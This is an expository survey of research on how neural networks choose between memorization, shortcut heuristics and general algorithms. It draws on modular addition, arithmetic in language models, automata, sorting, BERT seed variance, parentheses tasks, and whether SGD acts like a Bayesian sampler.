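Networks can learn modular addition by memorizing the answers or by using a general algorithm based on trigonometric functions. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, measured how large the weights must be for each solution to give answers with a certain confidence. To measure memorization alone, they trained networks on random labels. To measure the algorithm alone, they trained networks on large datasets and checked that more than 95 percent of the output came from the trigonometric part. Memorization needed larger weights as the dataset grew, but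 the algorithm did not. They estimated that the two solutions need equally large weights when the dataset has somewhat fewer than 1,500 pairs. With more data than that, the algorithm needs smaller weights than memorization.

If the relative efficiency of the algorithm and memorization decides the outcome, a network that has already learned the algorithm should lose it when the dataset shrinks. Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on all 12,769 pairs until they got every pair right, then continuing the training on a small subset. With the smallest subsets, accuracy on the other pairs fell almost to zero. With 800 to 1,000 pairs, some networks ended at around 70 percent. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the networks had already learned the algorithm and further training replaced it with memorized answers.

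The exact threshold varies. One network that started from random weights reached about 70 percent with roughly 2,000 pairs, twice as many as the networks that started with the algorithm needed. Varma and colleagues therefore call the idea of a single critical size oversimplified. At 6.8 bits per answer, 800 to 2,000 answers come to between 5,500 and 14,000 bits, so the algorithm takes about 9 to 21 times as many bits in a network as in Python. This conversion is crude because the size of weights is not measured in bits.

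The two measures can even favor different solutions. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) kept training networks after they had learned addition modulo 53, using weight decay, which also helps to remove memorized answers. The part of the network that performed the addition grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions, and the networks came to use nearly all of the 26 available frequencies. Weight decay penalizes the square of each weight, so one weight of size 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while two weights of size ½ that do the same job together add only ½. Spreading the work over many frequencies therefore lowers the penalty, though it makes the description longer. Training with weight decay favors the algorithm over the table, but it doesn't favor the shortest version of the algorithm.

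Schiffman also found that networks did not generalize within 50,000 steps when the modulus was 17, 13 or 11, and attributed this to the smaller number of available frequencies. Another possible explanation is that the table is too small. With a modulus of 17 it has only 289 answers, fewer than the networks of Varma and colleagues needed before the algorithm became more efficient than memorization.

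A similar threshold appears in a task without arithmetic. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studied networks that predict the next item in sequences produced by random processes. A network can memorize the processes in its training data and identify which one produced the sequence, or it can estimate the process from the sequence itself, which also works for new processes. The networks learned the second method only when their training data was diverse enough.

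### Why compression does not rule out shortcuts

In all of these cases, the alternative to a procedure of fixed length is a table that grows with the training set. A shortcut is also a procedure of fixed length, but it is shorter than the general one. The rules for parentheses illustrate the consequence. Storing the labels as a list takes one bit per training string, since half are true and half false. The other lengths are for rules written in Python.

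| Training strings | List of labels | EQUAL-COUNT | NESTED | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 bits | 208 bits | 320 bits | list |
| 250 | 250 bits | 208 bits | 320 bits | EQUAL-COUNT |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 208 bits | 320 bits | EQUAL-COUNT |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 bits | 208 bits | 320 bits | EQUAL-COUNT |

With more than 208 strings, a preference for short descriptions rules out the list, but it never leads to NESTED. The argument that explains why a network stops memorizing therefore gives no reason to expect the general rule when a shortcut fits the same data.

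Modular addition had no such shortcut because the training pairs were a random sample of all the pairs, which made it very unlikely that any short rule would fit them but fail widely elsewhere. By the error bound for short rules, we can be 95 percent confident that any rule no longer than `(a+b)%113`, which takes 72 bits, is right on at least 98.6 percent of all pairs if it fits the 3,830 training pairs.

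Training on only the 6,441 pairs whose sum is below 113 would have created a shortcut. The rule `a+b` fits all of them and takes 24 bits, a third of the length of the general rule. It is wrong on all 6,328 other pairs, where it gives a number too large to be a remainder. A learner that minimized program length in Python would still select it. Whether modular addition works as an example of compression therefore depends on how the experimenters sampled the pairs as well as on the network's bias.

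### How heuristics accumulate

Even when no single shortcut fits all the training data, a network can learn a collection of heuristics instead of the algorithm. Each heuristic is right on some inputs, so learning it lowers the loss immediately. The algorithm may not lower the loss until most of its parts are in place.

An invented example shows how this can lead to a longer solution. Encoding 10,000 training labels by guessing takes 10,000 bits, while a 600-bit algorithm would predict them all. The learner can also use 100-bit heuristics, each of which reduces the bits still needed for the labels by 30 percent. The first saves 3,000 bits, the second 2,100, and the tenth 121. An eleventh would save only 85 bits, less than its own length, so a learner that adds one heuristic at a time, and only if it shortens the total, stops at ten. Its solution uses 1,000 bits for the heuristics and 282 to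 correct their mistakes, which is more than twice the length of the algorithm.

From there, no small step leads to the algorithm if half of it predicts nothing. There is also little left to gain, since even the complete algorithm could remove only the last 282 of the original 10,000 bits of loss. The same effect keeps networks from learning slab features once a linear feature has reduced the loss. Gradient descent is even less likely to stop at ten heuristics, because the ordinary loss doesn't count the length of the rules.

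Modular addition is unusual because it has few useful heuristics. Knowing one of the two numbers reveals nothing about the answer, since every remainder is still equally likely. The parity of the sum is also unreliable, because subtracting the modulus, 113, reverses it. But the trigonometric algorithm can develop gradually. Nanda and colleagues found that it formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, long before accuracy on new pairs jumped. Varma and colleagues write that their explanation relies on there being no solutions between memorization and the algorithm, and that realistic tasks usually have many partial solutions.

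Ordinary addition does have solutions in between. If one number is 700, the sum is at least 700. If both numbers are even, so is the sum. If the last digits are 6 and 8, the sum ends in 4. Each of these facts narrows down the answer without requiring any carrying.

### Arithmetic in language models

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) looked for such partial rules in four language models dating from 2021 to 2024: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The models had to answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without first writing out any steps. For Llama3-8B, the numbers and answers lay between 0 and 1,000, because the model handles each number in this range as a single symbol.

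The researchers identified the important components by running a model on one problem while replacing one component's activity with its activity on a different problem. If the model's answer shifted toward the other problem's answer, the component was important. In Llama3-8B, the parts they identified accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance on these prompts. In the 16 layers that produce the answer, about 200 hidden units per layer, or roughly 1.5 percent, were enough.

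Most of these units responded to a simple pattern. One activated when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to a number's remainder when divided by a small number, or to the two numbers being equal. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the 3,200 units for each operation to at least one such pattern. For "226 − 68", several of these units each slightly raise the score of 158, and together they make it the highest. The researchers call this combination "a bag of heuristics".

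They tested the claim by switching units off. Removing all the units of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from about 95 percent, on problems where that heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. Removing units chosen to match a particular problem also lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of unrelated units. So the patterns contribute to the answers, although the researchers chose the categories and counted a unit as a match if its overlap with the pattern was above 60 percent.

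Naming a range between 0 and 1,000 takes about 19 bits, so a collection of 3,200 range rules would take around 60,000. A table of all 501,501 sums up to 1,000 would take 5 million bits, while a program for adding column by column takes a few thousand at most. The estimate for the collection is rough, because many of the units aren't range rules and the network also has to store how strongly each one counts. But it fits the researchers' conclusion that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorization and an algorithm.

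Heuristics also seem to accumulate over the course of training. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of Pythia from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic, to step 143,000, the last. The final heuristics appeared gradually. At each stage, those that lasted to the end accounted for an average of 79 percent of what all the heuristics contributed. The researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism or that an algorithm later replaced them.

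Later work has confirmed that the heuristic units exist but disputed whether they form part of a general algorithm. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) classified these units in three Llama models and found that they mostly keep the same role whether a problem is written in symbols, words or code, though less consistently for division. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that three language models use an algorithm very like the one for modular addition. The models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines its size with its position on several circles, and middle layers turn the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. A helix description with nine parameters fitted the activity of some layers better than a generic summary with 27 dimensions.

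*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of units for the hundreds, tens and ones digits, and concludes that the models do more than apply heuristics. It also describes an earlier finding that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku has one pathway for the rough size of a sum and another for its last digit.

These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A unit that responds to the remainder after division by 10 is a heuristic by Nikankin and colleagues' definition, but it is also part of a circular representation. Two partial rules can also together determine an answer. For example, if one rule places the sum of 226 and 68 between 290 and 299 and another gives its last digit as 4, the sum must be 294. A well-organized collection of heuristics can therefore work as an algorithm over the range of numbers the training data covers.

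Longer numbers are a better test of whether a model has the general procedure. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026), a small Llama model trained on arithmetic represented the last digits of both numbers, but hardly represented the last digit of their sum. Improving these representations did not stop accuracy from collapsing on numbers with more digits. But length can make a problem harder in two ways, since the model has to represent an unfamiliar number as well as add it. The result also comes from a single model with about a billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about much larger ones.

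### Shallow solutions to step-by-step tasks

A network's structure can also lead it away from the most compact algorithm. An automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that reads symbols one at a time and updates its state after each. The natural way to simulate it on 100 symbols is to perform 100 updates in a row. A transformer processes all the symbols at once in a limited number of layers, so it can't do this in a single pass with fewer than 100 layers.

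In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that much shallower solutions always exist. They then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using up to a million random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99 percent accurate on new sequences of the same kind. This shows that gradient descent can find shallow solutions, but not that it does so reliably. Some training runs were very unstable.

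Liu and colleagues use "shortcut" for any solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the sequence. A shortcut in this sense can be correct on every input, but the ones that the networks learned failed off-distribution. One automaton tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. A shallow network can count all the 1s at once and then decide whether the count is odd. When the researchers changed the share of 1s in the test sequences, accuracy fell, most of all for counts that were rare in training. It also dropped sharply on longer sequences. LSTMs, which update a state after each symbol, remained perfect in both tests.

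The likely cause is the final step, deciding whether the count is odd. This takes two characters in Python, `%2`, but for a network with ordinary activation functions it is like using a 101-slab feature, because the correct label changes at every number from 0 to 100. The network has to learn each slab from examples. When 1s and 0s are equally likely, only about one sequence in 3.5 million contains 75 or more 1s, so a million training sequences will probably include none. The network then learns a compact procedure for counting, but converts counts to labels with a lookup table that has no entries for counts missing from training.

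A harder automaton tracks the order of several objects as they change places. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained language models on a million such sequences and found signs of two methods. Some models combined neighboring moves into larger ones until a single move remained, which is a general algorithm. Others also relied on whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, an easily computed heuristic that rules out half of the possible orders. The tests could exclude other methods but could not prove that the models used exactly these. If this interpretation is right, the same network can use both an algorithm and a heuristic, and the heuristic may cause errors on unfamiliar inputs.

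*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of a simpler and a more complex solution. The researchers trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of distinct whole numbers, with 16 numbers per list in most experiments. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other places in the list. When the researchers switched off the second layer's attention, networks that had learned a one-stage solution still sorted perfectly, while those that had learned a two-stage solution failed completely.

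One-stage and two-stage networks both sorted random lists of the training length perfectly, but only the two-stage networks could sort longer lists. To find the next number, a one-stage network spreads its attention over about 3.6 candidates on average, and later parts of the network choose among them. This works when the numbers are far apart but fails on runs of consecutive numbers, even in short lists. Short random lists seldom contain such runs, but the numbers in a longer list drawn from the same range are closer together, and a list that uses every number in the range is one long run. The one-stage solution is therefore a shortcut if we measure simplicity by the number of attention steps.

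For finding the smallest number in a list, the result was reversed, and one-stage networks did better on longer lists than two-stage ones. Judged by the number of stages, the one-stage solution is simpler in both tasks, but it worked better on longer lists only when the task was to find the smallest number.

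## What differences between training runs say about the strength of the preference

Networks trained on the same task can learn different solutions, as the one-stage and two-stage sorting networks did. Researchers can measure how strongly training favors one rule over another by training the same network many times, changing only the seed (the random number that fixes the initial weights, the order of the training data, or both), and counting how often each rule appears.

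### From frequencies to bits

Suppose each training run draws a rule at random. The chance of drawing a rule is proportional to its weight under a simplicity prior, multiplied by the probability that the rule gives to the training labels. If rules A and B fit the labels equally well, the fit cancels out and only the lengths matter:

P(A) / P(B) = 2<sup>−L(A)</sup> / 2<sup>−L(B)</sup> = 2<sup>L(B) − L(A)</sup>

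The base-2 logarithm of the odds is therefore the difference in length.

| Share of runs with the shorter rule | Odds | Difference in length |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 bits |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.6 bits |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3.2 bits |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 6.6 bits |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 10.0 bits |

In Python, EQUAL-COUNT is 112 bits shorter than NESTED, so if Python length determined the preference, NESTED would appear about once in 5 × 10<sup>33</sup> runs. When two rules differ by hundreds of bits, every seed should learn the shorter one. If a few dozen runs are divided between two rules, the rules can differ by only a few bits in the encoding that governs training.

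We learn less about the strength of the preference when all runs learn the same rule, because the result gives only a lower bound. If 100 runs all learn the same rule, the other rule could still have a probability of up to 3 percent (with 95 percent confidence). This means the difference between the rules is at least about 5 bits, but it could also be 500.

The calculation assumes that training samples rules according to their probability. A learner that always returned the most probable rule would learn the same rule in every run, even if the two rules differed by only one bit. The calculation also assumes that both rules fit the labels equally well. If they don't, the difference in the number of bits needed to encode the labels counts too, and it grows with the dataset.

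The slab experiments of Shah and colleagues match the prediction. Networks with different starting weights used different features when the features were equally simple, but they all used a linear feature when there was one.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The best-known evidence of a split on natural data comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT is first pretrained on a large body of general text, then fine-tuned on a particular task. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pretrained model on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

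All 100 runs scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on held-out MNLI pairs, and on average two runs gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the pairs. McCoy and colleagues then used a test set built to expose reliance on heuristics. One heuristic is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. It fails on all the examples below, where the first sentence does not imply the second. Random guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

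| Type | Example | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap of subject and object | The doctor visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. / The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. / The author saw the judge. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
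| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. / The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. / The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Accuracy on swaps of subject and object ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent across training runs. McCoy and colleagues attribute this variation to a weak bias. They argue that the loss surface (the loss as a function of all the weights) has many local minima, points from which no small step lowers the loss. A weak bias does not favor one of these minima over another, so the one a run reaches depends on its random seed.

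The paper's own results show that the bias is strong for some types of sentence. On passives, all 100 networks gave the wrong answer almost every time, and at least four other types of sentence in the test set produced similar failures in every run. By the rule for unanimous runs, that is a preference of at least 5 bits for the wrong answer. Across the five types in the table, mean accuracy was 28 percent, well below chance, so the networks leaned toward the heuristic overall. The failures on passives may come from the pretrained weights that all the networks shared, or from a lack of counterexamples in MNLI, rather than from the architecture.

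A split like the one on swaps has three possible explanations. First, the rules may be nearly equal in length in the network's own code, whatever their lengths in Python. Second, the code may differ between runs, because it depends on the architecture and perhaps on the initial weights. If half the seeds favored one rule by 100 bits and the other half favored its rival by 100 bits, the overall split would be even, and the formula would wrongly give a difference of 0 bits. Third, early training steps may settle the outcome, in which case the frequencies are not the odds of any prior.

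Differences in the code are unlikely to explain the differences between the BERT runs, because all the copies had the same architecture and, except for the small classifier, started from the same pretrained weights.

### Separate basins in the loss surface

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues compared the weights of the five copies with the highest accuracy on the overlap counterexamples and the five with the lowest. They blended the weights of two copies, A and B, in varying proportions, αA + (1 − α)B. The loss on ordinary MNLI pairs rose to a barrier between copies from different groups but did not rise between copies from the same group, so the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss surface.

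Juneja and colleagues sorted all the copies into basins by measuring the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between each pair. The measurement needs only ordinary validation examples, but the resulting clusters predicted accuracy on the counterexamples far better than the sharpness of the loss around each network did. The researchers found similar clusters on a task of recognizing duplicate questions.

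Networks in both basins learn a shortcut instead of the general rule, and the seed determines which shortcut. Those in the smaller basin treat a sentence much like an unordered set of words. Those in the larger basin use grammar, but tend to classify a sentence as implying every complete clause in it, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" is taken to imply that the artist slept.

On the duplicate-question task, Juneja and colleagues also followed networks through fine-tuning. Some networks near the border drifted toward the larger basin, while those near the center of either basin moved further in, so more training would not bring all the networks to the same rule. This favors the path explanation, because a process that sampled freely from the whole loss surface would keep moving between basins, and its later position would not depend on where it started. Networks may still first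 enter each basin with the probabilities that some prior would give.

An exact tie also seems unlikely given the size of the data. Juneja and colleagues report a small but significant difference between the two clusters in accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs. MNLI has about 390,000 training pairs, so if one rule fits the labels better by only a thousandth of a bit per pair, the total difference is about 390 bits. The odds would be close to even only if a difference in the lengths of the rules cancelled this almost exactly.

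The networks share most of their internal processing. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) joined the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another. Joins within the first three quarters of the layers hardly affected accuracy on MNLI. Later joins reduced it significantly, but only when one copy came from the ten best on the counterexamples and the other from the ten worst. Both groups apparently compute much the same features and differ in how the last layers use them. If we take the shared features as given, the two rules could be closer in length than they look when written out in full.

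### 270 networks trained on parentheses

In the parentheses task, researchers know the two competing rules exactly, and both fit every training string. Li and colleagues trained transformers with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three strengths of weight decay. They trained each combination with five sets of initial weights and three orders of the data, for a total of 270 networks. Each network trained on 200,000 different strings five times and reached at least 99 percent accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind.

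The off-distribution test used 1,000 strings with equal numbers of open and close parentheses in the wrong order. False counts as the correct label for every string, so NESTED, which labels them all false, scores 100 percent, and EQUAL-COUNT, which labels them all true, scores 0 percent. FIRST-SYMBOL scores about 55 percent because that share of the strings begins with a close parenthesis.

| Layers | Networks | Exactly 0% | 90% or more |
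|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

Li and colleagues conclude that networks cluster by rule. The clustering is clearest in the one-layer networks, which all followed either EQUAL-COUNT or FIRST-SYMBOL on the test strings. It is less clear in the 90 three-layer networks, of which 20 scored below 10 percent, 13 scored 90 percent or more, and 57 scored in between. Only three of the 270 networks labeled every test string false, as NESTED requires.

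The number of layers strongly affected which rule a network learned, but the researchers detected no effect from the number of attention heads. One-layer networks never learned NESTED, and two-layer networks tended toward it more than three-layer networks did. All the LSTMs scored above 60 percent, so none learned EQUAL-COUNT. Weight decay made EQUAL-COUNT more common in networks with one or three layers and NESTED more common in networks with two.

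This is strong evidence that the code depends on the architecture and the training settings, so pooling results across them can be misleading. Of all 270 networks, 66 followed EQUAL-COUNT perfectly and 28 came close to NESTED, which the formula would turn into a preference of 1.2 bits for EQUAL-COUNT. That number is wrong for the one-layer networks, which never learned NESTED, and has the wrong sign for the two-layer networks.

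Networks with identical settings also differed, so architecture cannot explain all of the variation. Changing only the initial weights or only the order of the data often shifted accuracy on the test strings by at least 10 percentage points, and in the most extreme case by more than 90. Initial weights and data order mattered about equally.

#### A leftover heuristic

Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 followed FIRST-SYMBOL on the test strings. They could not have been following it on the training strings, where it is only about 75 percent accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks picked up FIRST-SYMBOL early in training and later learned to override it, but only on the kind of strings they trained on. Saved copies of one-layer networks that ended at EQUAL-COUNT support this, since many of them had scored about 55 percent on the test strings for a time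 earlier in training.

A single rule describes what these 18 networks do on both kinds of string. It returns true if the counts are equal and the string begins with an open parenthesis, and it fits all the training data. In Python it takes 39 characters, or 312 bits, which is 104 bits more than EQUAL-COUNT. A learner that sampled rules with a probability that halves for each extra bit of Python would choose it over EQUAL-COUNT about once in 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> runs, but 60 percent of the networks in the experiment ended with it.

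The path explanation accounts for this easily. FIRST-SYMBOL is easy to learn and immediately reduces the loss. The network later adds a way of comparing the counts, and since FIRST-SYMBOL no longer causes errors in training, removing it would not reduce the loss. Weight decay favors removing it, because it shrinks weights that do not help reduce the loss. All 60 one-layer networks trained with weight decay learned EQUAL-COUNT. By the formula, weight decay changed a preference of 0.6 bits for the longer rule into a preference of at least 4 bits for the shorter one.

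These frequencies also depend on when training stops. Networks that settled on NESTED often did so long after reaching 99 percent accuracy on the training distribution, so stopping training earlier would have produced fewer of them.

#### Differences inside the networks

Networks that give the same answers on training inputs can differ internally. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that distinguish positions where close parentheses outnumber open ones from positions where they don't. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96 percent scored above 50 percent on the test strings. But about a third of the networks that scored above 50 percent had no such head.

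But the heads do not always help the network follow the rule. When the researchers replaced the attention patterns with uniform attention, networks with one type of head became less accurate on the test strings, but networks with another type became more accurate. A network can follow NESTED fairly well even though one of its heads makes it less accurate. Li and colleagues conjecture that such heads either are side effects of learning NESTED or malfunction on unfamiliar strings. A side effect would be hard to explain if training simply selected the shortest description.

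### 278 pretraining runs

The copies of BERT shared their pretraining, so their differences arose during fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026) varied the pretraining seed in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as how far apart two of them are. Each city appeared only as a string of characters, without coordinates, so the networks had to infer the cities' locations from the statements.

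Yang and Park then fine-tuned every network to find the angle between two lines, each drawn between two cities. In the fine-tuning examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test combined cities from both groups, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees. Always giving the most common angle would score 0.10.

The final pretraining losses all lay within 5 percent of one another, but scores on the test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

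| Test score | Networks |
|---|---|
| 0.40 or more | 3 |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 12 |
| 0.205 to 0.30 | 47 |
| 0.205 or less | 216 |

Yang and Park count only scores above 0.205 as generalization between the groups, since networks pretrained without statements connecting the groups scored as high as 0.20. Most networks did well on new examples of the kind used in fine-tuning, with a median accuracy of 0.89, whether or not they generalized between the groups.

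Small differences in pretraining loss do not explain the spread in scores. Only 2 of the 27 networks with the lowest loss were among the 15 that scored at least 0.30. In a stricter test, Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of the networks from the point where each first reached the same loss, and the scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, which accounted for 74 percent of the variance when they fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen networks ten times each.

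If we divide the solutions into two kinds, 15 good networks out of 278 would mean a preference of about 4 bits against the good kind. This number depends on the cutoff, because the scores form a continuous range. The losses also make it hard to see the networks as samples from a Bayesian posterior (the prior updated on the training data). The networks read text one character at a time, with a loss a little below 1 per character, so a 1 percent difference in loss adds up to at least roughly 10,000 bits over a million characters. With that much data, sampling from the posterior would almost never return the networks with the higher losses.

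#### Initial weights and data order

If the initial weights determined the code, some sets of weights should give good results whatever the order of the data. Yang and Park tested this by combining the initial weights of each of ten seeds with the data orders of the other nine, and pretraining a network for each of the 90 combinations. A seed's original score had almost no correlation with how its initial weights did with other data orders (−0.12), or with how its data order did with other initial weights (0.02). The initial weights of the highest-scoring seed averaged only 0.15 with other data orders.

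Yang and Park conclude that the outcome depends on the combination of weights and order. Of the 90 combinations, 14 scored above 0.205 and 2 scored at least 0.30. With 90 new seeds, about 20 would have scored above 0.205 and 5 at least 0.30 on average, so a new combination behaves much like a new seed. Each combination was run only once, so the experiment cannot show whether a combination that scored well would do so again.

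Extreme sensitivity to small changes would produce the same pattern. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) repeated an experiment in which Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen had changed a single bit in a network's starting weights. This changed the network's predictions as much as a completely new seed would have, although Jordan found that the effect depends on how long training lasts. Changing one bit can hardly alter which rules are short in a network's code, so the result suggests that training amplifies tiny differences, which again favors the path explanation. However, the experiments measured predictions on ordinary test images rather than the choice between two known rules.

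Some networks differ little between seeds. Jordan estimated how much image classifiers vary in accuracy between training runs, after removing the chance effects of a limited test set. The standard deviation was about 0.03 percentage points on the training distribution and 0.26 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. Both are tiny compared with the 17 points for the copies of BERT on swaps of subject and object.

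#### Where the difference lies

Yang and Park traced the differences between their networks to the internal map of the cities. In a separate version of the experiment, supplying the true coordinates inside the network raised the mean score from 0.17 to 0.90, while shuffled coordinates left it at 0.17.

They also trained two poor networks to imitate a good one before and during fine-tuning. Copying the good network's internal activity raised their scores to 0.28 and 0.27. Copying only its predictions before fine-tuning left both at 0.07, although their predictions then matched the good network's more often. Two networks can therefore make almost the same predictions on the pretraining data and still differ in what they learn next. A prior over functions on the pretraining data does not capture this difference.

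The same effect may occur in language models trained on real text. Yang and Park fine-tuned ten versions of Pythia-410M, which differ only in pretraining seed, to combine two facts about invented people. On people whose facts they had never seen combined, the models' accuracy ranged from 0.30 to 0.54.

### Whether gradient descent samples from a prior

Differences between seeds can measure the preference in bits only if gradient descent acts like a sampler. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that training could sample from the Bayesian posterior if the noise that random batches add to the gradient were equally strong in every direction and everywhere on the loss surface. Training would then end in each minimum with a probability proportional to the evidence for it, which depends on how well the minimum fits the data and how much volume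 it occupies. Real networks don't meet this condition, because their noise varies with both direction and position on the loss surface.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) uses a narrower model, in which training with a constant step size moves toward one optimum and then bounces around it. This bouncing can approximate Bayesian sampling, but it doesn't determine which optimum the network reaches, and that is what matters for the copies of BERT.

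Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the idea by training a network with two hidden layers to tell even from odd handwritten digits. They used 10,000 training images and repeated the training up to a million times. They recorded each trained network's labels for 100 test images and counted two networks as the same function if all 100 labels agreed, so there are 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, possible functions. For comparison, they used an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks to estimate how often each function would appear if they sampled random weights that fit the training images.

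The two sets of frequencies agreed closely. A few dozen functions made up 90 percent of the results under both methods, and each function's probability usually differed by less than a factor of ten between the methods. The mean test error was 1.88 percent for gradient descent and 1.61 percent for random sampling. Results were similar for other optimizers, architectures and datasets, with smaller differences that depended on settings such as the batch size. These results support the view that training finds each function roughly in proportion to its share of parameter space.

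The agreement may arise largely because some images are harder than others. Mingard and colleagues found that, under both methods, a network's errors on different images are almost independent, so the probability of a function is roughly the product of the probabilities of its labels. If the same images are hard under both methods, the two methods will give similar probabilities to whole functions.

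The experiment also compares functions only on images from the training distribution. The same method, applied to the parentheses, would count networks that follow EQUAL-COUNT or NESTED as one function, because both rules give the correct label to every held-out string. The method therefore cannot show whether gradient descent chooses between these rules in proportion to their shares.

Even where the agreement holds, it is only to within a factor of ten, or 3.3 bits. An error of that size hardly matters for two functions whose shares differ by a factor of 10<sup>30</sup>, but it can turn an even split into 91 to 9. If the same accuracy applied to the one-layer networks without weight decay, which split 18 to 12, the true difference between their rules could be anything from about 4 bits in favor of the leftover heuristic to about 3 bits against it.

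The most plausible account combines near ties with path dependence. Large differences in share of parameter space exclude most rules, and the details of a training run decide among the few that remain. On this account, EQUAL-COUNT and the rule with the leftover heuristic differ by 104 bits in Python, but there is no such difference in the network's code. If path dependence is stronger than that, the difference could be large in the network's code too, and training could still end at the longer rule. Measuring the two rules' shares on strings with equal counts in the wrong order would separate these possibilities. A ratio near 18 to 12 would support sampling, while a ratio of many orders of magnitude in favor of EQUAL-COUNT would mean that training reached the longer rule despite a strong preference for EQUAL-COUNT.

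## Why simplicity on the training inputs does not determine behavior elsewhere

EQUAL-COUNT and the rule with the leftover heuristic disagree only on strings that never occur in training, so watching a network classify training strings cannot reveal which of the two it has learned. The same is true of any two rules that agree on the training inputs.

Let X be the set of training inputs, and let M be any score that depends only on a rule's outputs on X. If two rules f and g give the same output for every input in X, then M is computed from the same outputs for both, so M(f) = M(g).

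However elaborate the score M is, it can rank two rules only if they give different answers in training. This holds whether M is the loss, the network's average confidence, or the compressed length of its answers. Of the strings with ten open and ten close parentheses, 167,960 are in the wrong order and therefore absent from training. A rule can label each of them either way and still fit the data, so at least 2<sup>167,960</sup> rules get the same score as NESTED.

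Learning cost, the measure that Marty and colleagues used, cannot distinguish two rules that give the same labels on all the training data. On the original parentheses data, EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED have the same learning cost because the strings and labels are the same. Measuring the cost of NESTED alone would require strings like `)(()`. Marty and colleagues did get different lengths for color and shape, but they measured each feature by shuffling the others among the images, which breaks the links between features in the training data.

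### What each kind of measure can separate

Other measures of simplicity use more than the training outputs. Some depend on a rule's answers to all possible inputs, such as the compressed length of the list of all 128 answers to seven-bit inputs, or the share of parameter space that computes the whole function. Others depend on the program or weights that implement the rule, such as the program's length in Python or the size of the weights.

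| What the measure depends on | Can it separate EQUAL-COUNT from NESTED? | Can it separate a complete table of answers from a procedure that computes them? |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on training inputs | no | no |
| Outputs on all possible inputs | yes | no |
| Program or weights | yes | yes |

A "yes" means only that the measure can give different scores. Lempel-Ziv complexity covers all possible inputs, but it gave the same score to the two five-bit rules that random networks treat very differently. Measures over all inputs also depend on a choice of which inputs are possible, and measures of programs depend on a choice of code.

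Held-out data comes from the same source as the training data, so the loss on it can be a poor guide to behavior on other inputs. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) show this in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*. They trained networks to continue strings that start with b and contain an even number of a's, then gave them prompts that start with a. These prompts break the first rule, but the network can still follow the second by completing the string so that its total number of a's is even.

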